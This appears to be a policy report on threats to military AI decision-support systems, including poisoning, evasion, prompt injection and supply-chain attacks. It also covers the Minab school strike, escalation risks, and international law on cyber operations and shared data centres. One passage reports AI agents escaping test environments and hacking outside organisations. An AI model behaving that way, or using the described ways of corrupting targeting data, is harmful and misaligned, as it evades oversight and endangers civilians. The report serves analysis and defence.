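An attack can keep doing harm after defenders discover it. Suppose engineers restore the detector in the example to its normal performance, but the reviewers, who know it was attacked, cannot tell which entries to doubt. They discard half of the entries that a careful reviewer would have approved, keeping about 23 real targets instead of 45 and about five false ones instead of ten. This spares five wrongly chosen objects, which could mean civilian lives, but it also removes half of the real targets, so the share of entries that are real stays at 83%. Discarding entries raises that share only if reviewers reject false entries at a higher rate than real ones.

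Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a system more after it had failed, even if it was normally very reliable. None of these experiments measured what military staff do after being told that an enemy has tampered with their software. Deliberate tampering might do more lasting damage to trust than an ordinary mistake, because the enemy could try again. An enemy might get some of this effect by falsely claiming to have broken in.

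Staff who keep using the system may still have to slow down. Suppose an intruder could edit a database for six months and altered 20 records, while 40,000 others changed for ordinary reasons. If the staff don't know which 20 were altered, they have to check every changed record. At five minutes each, that is more than 3,300 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work for one person. They could check only the records needed for today's decisions, but each decision would then take longer.

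Switching to manual work may no longer be possible at the same scale. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If a staff of 20 turns off the software to avoid its errors, it also loses most of its capacity. That might be the right choice for strikes near civilians, where a delay usually does less harm than a mistake, but it would be a much worse choice for air defence, where the staff may have only minutes to respond.

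### Attack or ordinary fault?

When a detector suddenly starts missing vehicles, the cause may be adversarial patches or rain. Maven's accuracy has dropped sharply in bad weather, so a drop as large as the one in the example could happen without an attack. Inspecting the model's weights would not identify the cause, and the usual tests would not reveal a backdoor, so engineers might blame the camera.

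In a database, an entry that an intruder has changed to "military" looks the same as one that was correct ten years ago but is now out of date. The change log would show the difference, but an intruder with administrator rights may have edited it.

Small attacks can also be hard to distinguish from random variation. Suppose an enemy hides only one type of launcher, and two of the 50 targets are of that type. The detector then finds about 43 targets instead of 45. Chance alone typically moves that number by about two, since √(50 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 2.1. Nobody would see the attack in the daily totals, even though the two launchers may be the most important targets.

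Faults are also much more common than attacks, so staff usually do well to assume a fault. Suppose an enemy tampers with a system on one day in 100. A strange cluster of errors appears on 80% of the days with tampering and on 10% of the days without it. When a cluster appears, the chance of tampering is

(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 7.5%

An officer who blames a fault rather than an intrusion will be right more than nine times out of ten. The remaining risk is large for a system that helps to choose targets, and after a dozen false alarms the staff may stop reporting clusters. The two explanations also call for different responses. A restart or a software update might cure a fault but could erase evidence of an intrusion, and an update controlled by the intruder could make things worse.

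### The Minab school strike

The targeting chain behind the strike on the primary school in Minab may have failed without a cyberattack. If the reported death toll is right, the strike was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991, according to a letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026).

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that, according to the military's preliminary findings, the United States had fired the Tomahawk missile and outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. Sources who spoke to The Washington Post (2026) thought an intelligence error on the target list had probably caused it.

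The site's history makes that plausible. According to Just Security, the school shares a block with buildings that the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards used. Air Force Times reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show the school inside the Guards' compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a secondhand summary of Bloomberg's reporting, reports that US military databases still listed the location as a Revolutionary Guards facility.

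Accounts differ on who could have known that the target information was outdated. Semafor reports that reviewers working from it would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN of repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and said that bypassing them contributed directly to the strike. Both accounts could be true if senior officers knew that much of the data was old and the people who reviewed this entry did not. In that case the staff's confidence was badly calibrated even though someone in the organisation had the information to correct it.

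The role of AI is less clear. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon in March whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target, and none of these accounts gives a definite answer. Maven was widely used in the campaign, but it may have ranked this entry, displayed it or played no part. Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI. According to The Yeshiva World, Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets independently and cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If they are right, Maven could have passed on the old entry without being the source of the error.

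The full findings might settle some of this, but they were still unpublished in late September. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school. Investigators submitted findings to US Central Command in April. Another official told CNN that the later delay came from having to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. None of these accounts blames tampering. Investigators who suspected it would have had to search the same layers and also check whether the records were genuine.

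Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, The Yeshiva World reports. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and analysts use more open-source material to look for civilian activity. Some targeting experts have proposed automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. Such checks might have caught the error at Minab, because the school had a website. They would also give an enemy a new reason to plant false information, since a convincing website for a fake school might get a real military building removed from the target list.

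## How likely are these attacks, and could they cause escalation?

No armed force appears to have publicly confirmed a poisoning, evasion or prompt-injection attack on an AI-DSS in service. Warnings about such attacks are based on laboratory work, civilian incidents and scenarios. Several simpler attacks on soldiers' accounts, phones and digital maps have been publicly reported, most of them from the war in Ukraine.

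The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened. People who use a poisoned system may never see the original manipulation, as a 2026 report from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies notes. A military that did find tampering might hide it to avoid revealing to the enemy what had worked. The attacker also has reason to stay silent, because data poisoning works only until the victim finds the bad data. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published at West Point, argues for secretly degrading adversaries' AI in this way.

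How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how often such attacks become public. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% chance that at least one has happened. If the public would hear about it only 10% of the time, the chance after hearing nothing is

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 28%

which is almost no change. If the public would hear about it 80% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%. The true rate is unknown, but secrecy on both sides suggests that it is low.

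Officials' statements give little evidence of how likely these attacks are. Jennifer Swanson, speaking as the US Army's software acquisition chief, told a conference, "I don't think our data is poisoned now", according to Breaking Defense. Her wording expresses a belief rather than a finding. She also said that any commercial language model learning from the internet "is poisoned today", but that her main concern was the algorithms that will inform battlefield decisions. Maven now runs commercial language models, so the commercial models and the battlefield algorithms overlap.

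### Delta, Groza and soldiers' phones

Ukraine's Delta is the best-documented target among digital battle-management systems. It began as a shared map and now includes Avengers, an AI platform that automatically detects enemy equipment, according to Censor.NET's *DELTA combat system successfully passes independent cybersecurity assessment*. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels* reports that Denys Shmyhal, as defence minister, ordered the use of Delta throughout the country's forces.

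In December 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency response team warned of phishing messages aimed at Delta's users. The attackers had taken over a Defence Ministry employee's email account and used it to tell users to update Delta's security certificates. The supposed update was malware that copied documents and browser data. The warning is not evidence that anyone entered Delta itself.

In August 2023, Ukraine's security service said it had blocked Russian military intelligence hackers from entering the network that Ukrainian troops use to share combat data. Russian forces had captured Ukrainian tablets on the battlefield, and the hackers planned to use them to spread malware to other Android devices. Later that month, cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published an analysis of the malware, which they called Infamous Chisel. It searched devices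 for information, including data from Ukrainian military apps. The agencies rated its components as only low to medium in sophistication. The captured tablets mattered more than the malware's sophistication because they already had access to the network.

Other claims are much harder to assess. On 1 November 2022, Ukraine's defence ministry said that it had found no breach of Delta and that Russian propaganda sources were spreading stories of a hack to discredit the system (Petrenko, 2022, *Defence Ministry reports new Russian psyop against Ukraine's Armed Forces*). Four years later, a pro-Russian hacker called PalachPro claimed to have broken into Delta and taken soldiers' personal data and unit locations, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru. That claim remains unconfirmed. DFRLab's *Pro-Kremlin actors seed narratives to undermine Western military aid to Ukraine* (2025) examines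 a similar story from August 2025, in which a group said it had entered Ukraine's command systems and found records of 1.7 million dead servicemen. DFRLab could not verify the material but found that its promoters were closely aligned with the Kremlin.

Both sides have an interest in what the public believes about Delta. Ukraine's defence ministry says independent experts checked the system against more than 160 security requirements and found no deviations. This is better evidence than a bare denial, but attackers can still get into a system that meets every requirement if a user gives away a password.

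The closest public case to an integrity attack on a fielded targeting system involves Russia's Groza, an app that connects reconnaissance drones, commanders and artillery. Hackers replaced part of its map data with Ukrainian flags and inscriptions, according to Militarnyi's *Hackers Breach Russian Glaz/Groza Combat Control System*. Users complained that they could not connect and that they could not remove images that kept reappearing. The account comes from one online community, "Where is Russia today", and does not mention any AI in Groza.

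The flags made the attack obvious, so its main effect was to make the app unusable. Someone with the same access might have been able to shift the map by a few hundred metres instead. Soldiers would have been less likely to notice that change and could have aimed at the wrong place. It is unclear whether the hackers could also have changed the troop positions that users plot on the map.

Some intruders spy on a system without disrupting it. Militarnyi's *InformNapalm* reports that Ukrainian hackers broke into the accounts of dozens of Russian military personnel and watched the monitoring systems that drone operators used. They passed what they saw to Ukraine's forces around the clock but did not control the drones. If they had altered the data, they would have risked losing their access.

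Attackers also target soldiers' phones directly. In September 2026, Ukrainian soldiers were sent malware over Signal that was disguised as DeepStateMap, a popular public map of the front, according to Объектив's *Хакеры атакуют военных ВСУ вируснным софтом в виде карты DeepStateMap* (2026). Militarnyi's *Hackers Create Fake Ukrainian Army Brigade Websites and Air-Raid Alert Apps* describes another campaign that month against iPhones and Android phones. Neither campaign involved an AI model, but a soldier's phone may hold passwords, photographs and messages that help an intruder reach such a model.

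These cases overrepresent attacks that are easy to notice, such as fake apps and flags on a map, because a successful poisoning attack might never be discovered. They do show that attackers with a strong motive and years of practice still find passwords and phones worth targeting.

### Why attackers seldom need gradients

Many laboratory attacks on detectors depend on gradients, which show how each part of an input changes a model's loss. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, doubt that real attackers will often use them. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), they argue that an intruder can often reach the same goals more practically by attacking the software and data around the model. They base this partly on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues. The table applies their argument to an AI-DSS.

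| Attacker's aim | By manipulating the model's inputs | By using ordinary access |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a vehicle | Design a patch that the detector misreads | Delete the vehicle's record |
| Flood analysts with false detections | Create many misleading objects | Lower the threshold for reporting an object |
| Slow the system down | Send inputs that take unusual amounts of computing | Occupy its processors with other work |
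| Copy the model | Send it a very large number of queries | Copy the file that holds its weights |

Civilian incidents show how these attacks could happen. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Some common model file formats can contain code as well as weights, and the code runs when a developer loads the file, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the model classifies images. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. Some installation tools chose the malicious version, which collected usernames and files from the computers that installed it.

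Recent spying in Ukraine has used similarly simple methods. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russia-linked cyber spies target Ukraine's war crimes investigations, military aid routes*, reports that a group called Gorbag has used fairly basic malware since at least February 2025 to steal documents and passwords from Ukrainian organisations, including defence bodies. The group quickly takes what it wants, then removes traces of the malware.

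Smith and Ingram's comparison assumes that the attacker already has access to the system, but gaining access is often the hardest part. A soldier with no access to Maven cannot delete a vehicle's record but can put a net over the vehicle. Planting text does not require access either. Their argument is therefore strongest against optimised patches and query-based copying, which take specialist skill and may still fail, and much weaker against camouflage, decoys or false documents.

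### New weaknesses or old ones?

Analysts disagree about whether AI creates a new kind of weakness in military systems. Saltini (2024) argues in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* that AI-enabled systems are highly vulnerable in ways that traditional platforms are not, because attackers can corrupt the training data or exploit flaws in what the model has learned. Writing for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, she adds that attacking a model often takes less skill and money than building one. Making a model more robust often reduces its performance, and fixing one weakness may make another worse.

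Kunertova agrees about the danger, but her foresight study concludes that AI's vulnerabilities are not fundamentally new compared with existing cyber risks. In her view, the consequences are greater because a force that relies on AI to see, decide and act loses more when someone interferes with it.

After the document review and interviews, policy specialists and scholars tested the study's assumptions at a closed, unclassified workshop in Washington, where nobody could attribute remarks to a speaker. The experts identified four actions as the most likely against military AI:

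- blinding the sensors on surveillance platforms, so that new data stop arriving
- spreading misinformation to confuse algorithms with data that fit no pattern
- physically damaging undersea cables
- spying on suppliers' private laboratories

None of the four requires calculating a gradient. The study also ranks people as the most vulnerable element, followed by data, algorithms and computing power. It mentions personalised phishing, social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), cognitive bias and the loss of skills as machines take over tasks. The attempts on Delta's users fit this ranking well.

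The ranking is still a collection of opinions. The study does not report how many experts took part or how much they disagreed, and it gives no probabilities or dates for the four attacks, so nobody can later measure the forecast's accuracy. Experts also get little feedback on such attacks because both sides hide them. Iranian drones hit Amazon's Gulf data centres four weeks before the study appeared on 30 March 2026. Kunertova discusses damage to data centres, but it is not among the four most likely attacks. The experts were thinking about NATO and probably gave their views before the strikes, but ranking computing power as the least vulnerable element now looks doubtful.

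The evidence also supports some of Saltini's claims better than others. She calls integrity attacks the most prevalent form, but most known attempts on battle-management systems aimed to steal information. Her claim that integrity attacks need little expertise is more convincing for phishing and planted text than for poisoned detectors or printed patches. Kunertova notes that attackers targeting military AI need prior intelligence about which datasets and processing centres to target.

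Much of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Kunertova has the stronger evidence on how intruders get in, because stolen accounts, captured devices and careless suppliers were problems long before AI. Saltini has the better case on what happens inside a model. Engineers can correct a faulty line of ordinary code, but they cannot simply locate and delete the weights that make up a backdoor. Language models, which militaries have adopted widely since she wrote, are another example, because they process instructions and data together. A military that took only Kunertova's view might secure its accounts and networks well and still install a corrupted model.

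### AI-assisted attackers

AI also gives attackers a better tool for breaking in. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton commands the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command and directs the agency that runs much of its network. In September 2026 he told a conference that the Pentagon had put off maintaining its networks for three decades, to its "potential peril" (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*).

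Stanton said that defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws, but that AI can now chain seemingly insignificant ones into an attack. For example, one flaw might reveal a username, a second might let an intruder reset the password, and a third might give that account more access than it should have, though each could look too minor to fix quickly.

Finding a useful chain of flaws by hand is slow. A network with 50 minor flaws has 50 × 49 × 48 = 117,600 ordered sequences of three. At ten minutes per sequence, one person would need almost ten working years to test them all. A thousand copies of an AI agent at the same pace would need about 20 hours. The real gap is smaller because a skilled hacker would skip most of the hopeless combinations, but the agents could skip them too.

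Stanton also said that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can exploit before a fix exists, had grown tenfold. Some of that growth may come from defenders, who use AI to search their own software. What matters is how many flaws are open to attack at one time:

open flaws = flaws attackers find per month × months until each is fixed

If attackers find two vulnerabilities a month and each takes a month to fix, about two are open at any moment. If they find 20 a month, about 20 are open, unless defenders cut the repair time to three days, which would bring the number back to about two. AI increases the rate at which attackers find vulnerabilities, and the delayed maintenance that Stanton described keeps repair times long.

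Recent accidents show that AI agents can already break into real networks. By the time Stanton spoke, several leading AI companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. Anthropic had reported its fourth such incident the day before. Lawrence does not describe these incidents as attacks on military systems, and a classified network is harder to reach than an ordinary company's. But after these incidents, it is difficult to argue that such intrusions will always need a team of skilled people.

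Defenders can use agents too, and the US Army is building some to search its networks. But Stanton said he would not allow an agent on his network unless its operators understood what it was doing. An agent that changed a setting in a way its operators did not understand might cut off a soldier's radio in combat. Attackers do not have to worry about disrupting their victim's network, so they can act faster.

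AI therefore makes attacks through ordinary access more likely, and an intruder with that access can damage an AI-DSS just by editing its records. There is less reason to think AI makes a printed patch more likely to work, since an attacker still has to deal with distance, angle and weather. Many intruders will also still break in without AI, as Rajic and Chaillan think the Cloud One hackers probably did.

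### Corrupting data as a strategy

More armed forces now depend on AI analysis, so their data is a more valuable target. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that armed forces could adopt data corruption as a strategy now that their enemies rely on AI to analyse so much information. It cites decision-support systems in the United States, Russia, China and Israel, as well as reports that Iran has used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. It also warns that the implications for civilian uses of data could be profound.

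Unlike a single act of deception, a strategy of this kind would aim to make many decisions worse over months or years. Before a war, a state might alter commercial maps, add false articles to public archives or tamper with shared image collections. In one example from the Lieber Institute's article, contaminated terrain data causes surveillance software to misread the features of a battlefield. The article predicts that adversaries will use the same methods against the United States, so a country that adopts the strategy should also expect to be a target.

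Civilians could suffer because they use much of the same data as the military. A false report of a bridge closure, meant to delay a military convoy, could also delay an ambulance. False data could also mislead the attacker's own forces if both armies buy images from the same company or search the same social networks.

The attacker also has trouble telling whether the corruption has worked. An attacker who uses a patch or a decoy can see the missile miss, but poisoned data may never enter the enemy's training set, or a later version of the model may not learn from it. A general would be reckless to plan an offensive around an effect that nobody can check. Data corruption seems more useful as a cheap way to add errors and doubt to an enemy's decisions than as a replacement for other weapons.

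People may come to doubt a system even without a successful attack. If Ukraine's account of the 2022 claims is right, the Delta stories were meant to make people distrust a working system. An officer who believed them might have stopped sharing positions on the map, which could have disrupted that officer's use of it about as much as a real intrusion.

### A false alarm

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that failures in an AI-DSS could cause unintentional escalation, even when a human remains formally in control. Saltini extends this concern to nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states hesitate to put AI into the critical functions of nuclear command, but ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems pass information to nuclear command. If an attacker corrupted one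 of those systems, leaders might see false signs of an imminent attack and respond.

On 9 November 1979, data from a test scenario entered the live warning system at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, and its computers showed a large Soviet missile attack. American fighters took off, but officers checked the radar and satellite data directly and found no missiles. The case supports Saltini's first step, in which bad data produce a convincing alarm, and shows the value of a separate source that the bad data have not reached.

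Tampering is dangerous because the alarm looks the same as before. Suppose that on one day of a severe crisis, the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000. A warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000. When it sounds, the chance that an attack is real is

(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 91%

Now suppose an intruder's changes raise the rate of false alarms to one day in 100. The chance that an alarm is real drops to about 9%, but officers who don't know about the intrusion would still have good reason to put it at 91%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an intrusion could make most of a reliable system's alarms false without any visible change.

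The weakest part of this argument is the attacker's motive. A state gains little by faking its own missile launch against a nuclear-armed enemy, since the enemy would retaliate against it. A third country or a terrorist group might want to provoke a war between two other countries. Escalation by accident seems at least as plausible. For example, spies might damage a warning system while trying to copy its data, or the victim might discover the spying and mistake it for preparation for a first strike.

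Saltini describes two other routes to a nuclear crisis. A state that thinks its enemy can deceive its warning systems may be tempted to strike first. And if connected conventional forces fail one after another, a state might consider limited nuclear use to restore deterrence. Both are possible, but neither is known to have happened, and the second would require far more damage than any publicly known attack on a military AI system has caused.

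### Effects on the ground

Kunertova reaches a calmer conclusion. Participants in her workshop considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by AI-guided drones, and compared seven possible responses by how far each might escalate the conflict. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They saw economic sanctions as a slower tool. They considered a nuclear weapon designed to destroy electronics the least likely and most escalatory response, and agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

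From this discussion, Kunertova concludes that whether an attack is escalatory depends on the choice of target, the physical damage and whether people die, rather than on the use of AI itself. Other research she cites supports this, finding that cyberattacks have sometimes helped to restrain a crisis and that attacks on large drones are less likely to lead to escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. A planted document that delays a supply convoy would therefore probably provoke a much milder response than a missile that kills its drivers.

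However, the workshop did not test Saltini's scenario. Participants in the Baltic exercise knew that an attack was happening and had to choose a response. In a false alarm, leaders would have to decide whether there had been an attack at all, and they would be relying on screens that could show a hundred incoming missiles when none had been launched.

Kunertova partly agrees, writing that AI's speed, autonomy and opacity can increase the risk of inadvertent escalation, and that people under time pressure may rely more heavily on compromised outputs. She also thinks that a successful attack on a system essential to a military unit may warrant a stronger response than an ordinary exchange of cyberattacks. But in the scenario she considers most plausible for the coming decade, cable cuts and intrusions into data centres are routine and the risk of escalation is low.

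Her conclusion seems right for most attacks an AI-DSS is likely to face, because their effects are limited and leaders usually have time to investigate. If software falsely reports that an armoured brigade is gathering near a border, a government can send an aircraft to look. The government has much less time to check a report of incoming nuclear missiles, which can reach their targets in half an hour or less.

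Kunertova recommends that NATO members agree in advance on what would trigger a response and delegate authority to commanders for situations that move too fast for consultation. This could prevent paralysis during a real attack, but skipping consultation would also remove a chance for another government to report that its own satellites and radars show no attack.

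## What does international law say when the infrastructure lies in several countries?

The main rules on choosing targets in the law of armed conflict apply to "attacks". Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in ...". A missile strike on a data centre is plainly an attack, but states disagree about whether changing a few of its records is one too. If the data centre is in a country that has stayed out of the war, the law of neutrality also matters.

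Anyone who launches an attack has to follow three rules:

- Distinction: attack only military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- Precautions: take all feasible steps to check the target and reduce harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if it would break either of the other rules.

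The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the protocol, but these rules bind them as customary law, which develops from practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them. Looser limits apply to operations that fall short of an attack. Commanders must still take "constant care" to spare civilians, but they don't have to apply the proportionality rule (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026, *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*).

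### When is a cyber operation an attack?

If an intruder changes entries in the enemy's targeting database during a war, without damaging equipment or being noticed by staff, whether this is an attack depends on which definition a state accepts. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, sets out five possible positions in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), but places only Ukraine among them. The table classifies the other states by their own statements, most of them from *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a page by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia.

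| A cyber operation is an attack if it | States close to this view | Is the corrupted database an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| (no cyber operation is an attack in itself) | None publicly | No |
| is likely to kill, injure or cause physical damage | Israel, Denmark | Only if the false entries are likely to lead to deaths or damage |
| does any of that, or forces the victim to replace hardware | Ukraine's defence ministry | The same, because engineers can correct records without replacing hardware |
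| disables a system, even without physical damage | France, Ireland, Costa Rica | Probably, if the database can no longer do its job |
| corrupts or destroys data, even if the system still works | Germany; Pakistan, for data that critical civilian infrastructure needs | Yes on Germany's wording; Pakistan's does not cover a military database |

Even the narrow view covers some operations that cause harm indirectly. Israel gives the example of a cyber operation that cuts the power at a military airfield and is expected to make an aircraft crash. By the same logic, changing a target's coordinates to those of an apartment block would be an attack, because deaths are a foreseeable result, but hiding the intruder's own lorries would not. A lawyer could still dispute the coordinates example, since Israel requires "adequate causal proximity" and a commander has to approve the strike before anyone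 dies.

France's test is whether a system still provides the service it was set up for. A database full of false locations clearly fails this test. But if an intruder has altered 20 of 40,000 records, nearly all of the database's answers are still correct, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the intruder has disabled it.

The hardware test can also produce odd results. Whether the Viasat hack meets it may depend on whether Viasat could have reset the modems it replaced. Inna Zavorotko, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's international law division, considers the hack an unlawful, indiscriminate attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026), she also writes that the 2023 hack of Kyivstar, a Ukrainian mobile operator, can plausibly be treated as an attack under the hardware test. That hack cut off about 24 million subscribers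 for two days, but she does not say what hardware Kyivstar had to replace.

Germany and Costa Rica define "attack" broadly, but both exclude merely breaking into a network and copying data. Under their legal definitions, copying a model's weights in this way would not be an attack.

An attack can also be lawful. A state at war may generally corrupt an enemy's targeting database, because the database is a military objective. But if corrupting it counts as an attack, the state must consider the civilians whom a misdirected missile might kill, so a broad definition of "attack" restrains the state more than a narrow one.

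By the end of 2025, 36 states had published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace. Biggio and Kastelic find that 24 states mention the meaning of "attack": 12 take a broad view, six a narrow one, and six leave the question open. These counts depend partly on interpretation. For example, New Zealand refers to "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack", which Biggio and Kastelic classify as narrow and CCDCOE as broad. The United States tells states to consider the nature and scope of an operation's effects but sets no clear threshold.

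### Is data an object?

The rules protect civilian "objects", and it is unclear whether these include data. Only 11 states have addressed the question. Seven think data can be an object, two are undecided, and Israel and Denmark think it cannot, arguing that an object has traditionally meant something visible and tangible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) replies that excluding essential civilian data, such as medical records and bank accounts, would create an important gap in protection.

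Biggio and Kastelic imagine an operation against the power supply of two data centres, one that runs military simulations and one that stores social security records. If the operation is likely to start fires, everyone agrees that it is an attack. But a state that does not treat data as an object would count only the damage to physical things, such as the building and servers, and not the loss of the records.

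Under the narrow view, an operation that is likely to delete the data without breaking anything is not an attack. Under the broad view, all three rules apply, and malicious software that spread uncontrollably from military to civilian files would be unlawful. An attacker might also have to delete a military file instead of bombing the building that holds it, if deletion gave a similar advantage with less danger to civilians.

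The two views differ less than they seem to, because Israel and Denmark still count an operation against data as an attack if it is likely to injure people or damage physical things. Deleting hospital records could qualify if patients would die without them. Pension and tax records are harder to classify, because losing them can ruin people financially without injuring anyone.

### When does a shared data centre become a target?

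Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time.

Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt apply the test to cloud data centres in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. The particular building must serve the military or be about to, so a company's contract with an armed force is not enough. A centre that runs a targeting model during the war would qualify, but one that only trained the model before the war would not, unless the military still uses the centre or plans to use it again.

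A building can still be a military objective when its data is backed up elsewhere, but an attacker gains less by hitting it. If an army keeps identical data at three sites, destroying one barely slows the army down. The proportionality rule then permits much less civilian harm.

Once part of a building qualifies as a military objective, lawyers generally treat the whole building as one, but they disagree about how to count the civilian parts. For example, a bomb dropped on a data centre with 10,000 servers would probably destroy them all, even if an army used only 500 and banks, shops and hospitals used the other 9,500.

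- On the view that Klonowska and Schmitt attribute to the United States and Israel, the 9,500 civilian servers have no separate weight, because nobody can bomb one part of the building without damaging the rest.
- On the ICRC's view, the attacker must count the loss of the 9,500 servers as civilian harm and look for a way to spare them.

Under both views, the attacker must count foreseeable deaths and injuries outside the building, such as those of patients who depend on a hospital's software. Inconvenience, such as a few days without online banking, does not count unless it leads to something like severe hunger. Experts disagree about whether the loss of a service can ever count as harm in itself.

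In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers take a much stricter view than either of the other two. They argue that a bomb cannot hit only the military servers in a shared data centre, so a strike on the centre risks being indiscriminate even if an army uses it. This would make most shared clouds unlawful targets for bombs.

Cloud computing also makes the first step, checking the target, unusually difficult. Buzatu (2026) points out in *Bombing Clouds* that providers move work between sites and that outsiders cannot see what a given building is processing at any moment. If in doubt, the attacker must treat the building as civilian, so an army could gain this protection by hiding its computing among civilian work.

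The law requires defending states to take feasible steps to protect their own civilians from the effects of attacks, which can include keeping military computing out of civilian buildings. Moffet and Travers compare a shared cloud to a munitions factory in a residential area. But the duty covers only what is practicable, and some armed forces say they cannot get comparable computing power anywhere else. Even if a state fails to separate military from civilian computing, its enemy must still follow the rules on attacks.

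### The Gulf strikes

Nobody outside the governments and companies involved can say for certain whether Iran's March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centres were lawful, because most of the facts needed to apply the legal test are not public.

| Missing fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether any armed force used these buildings or was about to | If not, they were civilian objects |
| What Iran knew before it launched the drones | An attacker has to check first and treat a doubtful building as civilian |
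| What military work Iran expected to disrupt | The advantage must be definite, not speculative |
| Which civilian services ran there, and what Iran could foresee | These determine how much civilian harm Iran had to consider |
| Whether Iran was aiming at the data centre in Bahrain or at something nearby | Accidental damage falls under different rules from a deliberate strike |

Lawfare reports that Iran has said the US military used the centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations. If so, the buildings could have been military objectives. But Klonowska and Schmitt note that the Pentagon normally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises unless an official approves an exception. They think any military use of the Gulf centres more likely involved running AI close to the fighting than storing data.

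Iran's other statements weaken its case. An attacker may not bomb a building to find out what it does, yet Iranian media gave that as the aim. The Intercept (2026) reports that on 11 March the semi-official Tasnim news agency listed dozens of facilities in the region, including some owned by Microsoft and Google, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". The list suggests that Iran was selecting targets by owner, but the law requires evidence about each building.

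Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt say only that the strikes were unlawful if no armed force was using the centres or almost certain to use them. Their caution seems right, because Iran may have had intelligence it has not published. But it was Iran's duty to check, and nothing it has published shows that it did. The same questions apply to the US and Israeli forces that reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

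### Neutral countries and the telegraph rule

A neutral state takes no part in a war between other states. The states at war, called belligerents, must not fight on its territory. In return, the neutral state must stay impartial and stop them from using its territory for military operations. According to *Mandatory Neutrality Law* (Tang, 2026), it also may not supply belligerents with warships, ammunition or other war material. Some lawyers argue that the UN Charter or later state practice has loosened these duties, and Tang examines whether they are still binding.

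Article 8 of the 1907 Hague Convention V makes an exception for telegraph and telephone cables. A neutral state need not stop a belligerent from using those on its territory, whether the state or a private company owns them. Several governments apply the same idea to the internet. CCDCOE's *Neutrality* quotes Austria's view that merely transmitting data through a neutral country does not violate neutrality. France agrees, provided the traffic has no effect on the neutral country.

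A cloud does more than a cable. If a drone image crosses a neutral country on its way to a server at home, the old rule fits well. If a server in the neutral country stores the image, runs a detector on it and returns a ranked list of targets, the country is hosting part of the military's work. States' positions point in different directions:

- The Czech Republic says a neutral state may not let a belligerent use computing infrastructure on its territory for military purposes, but exempts public networks such as the internet.
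- The United States generally considers it lawful for belligerents to use publicly available communications infrastructure.
- Denmark assumes that belligerents may not use infrastructure in neutral territory for acts of war.
- Israel doubts whether the rule protecting neutral territory applies in cyberspace at all, because it already differs between land, sea and air.

Austria also cites an older rule that bars belligerents from setting up communications stations in neutral territory. The same rule bars them from using stations they built there before the war for purely military purposes and never opened to the public. By analogy, a commercial cloud that anyone can rent looks more like a public cable, while a closed cloud built for one army looks more like a forbidden station. This is an inference from the old rules, and none of these states makes the distinction explicitly.

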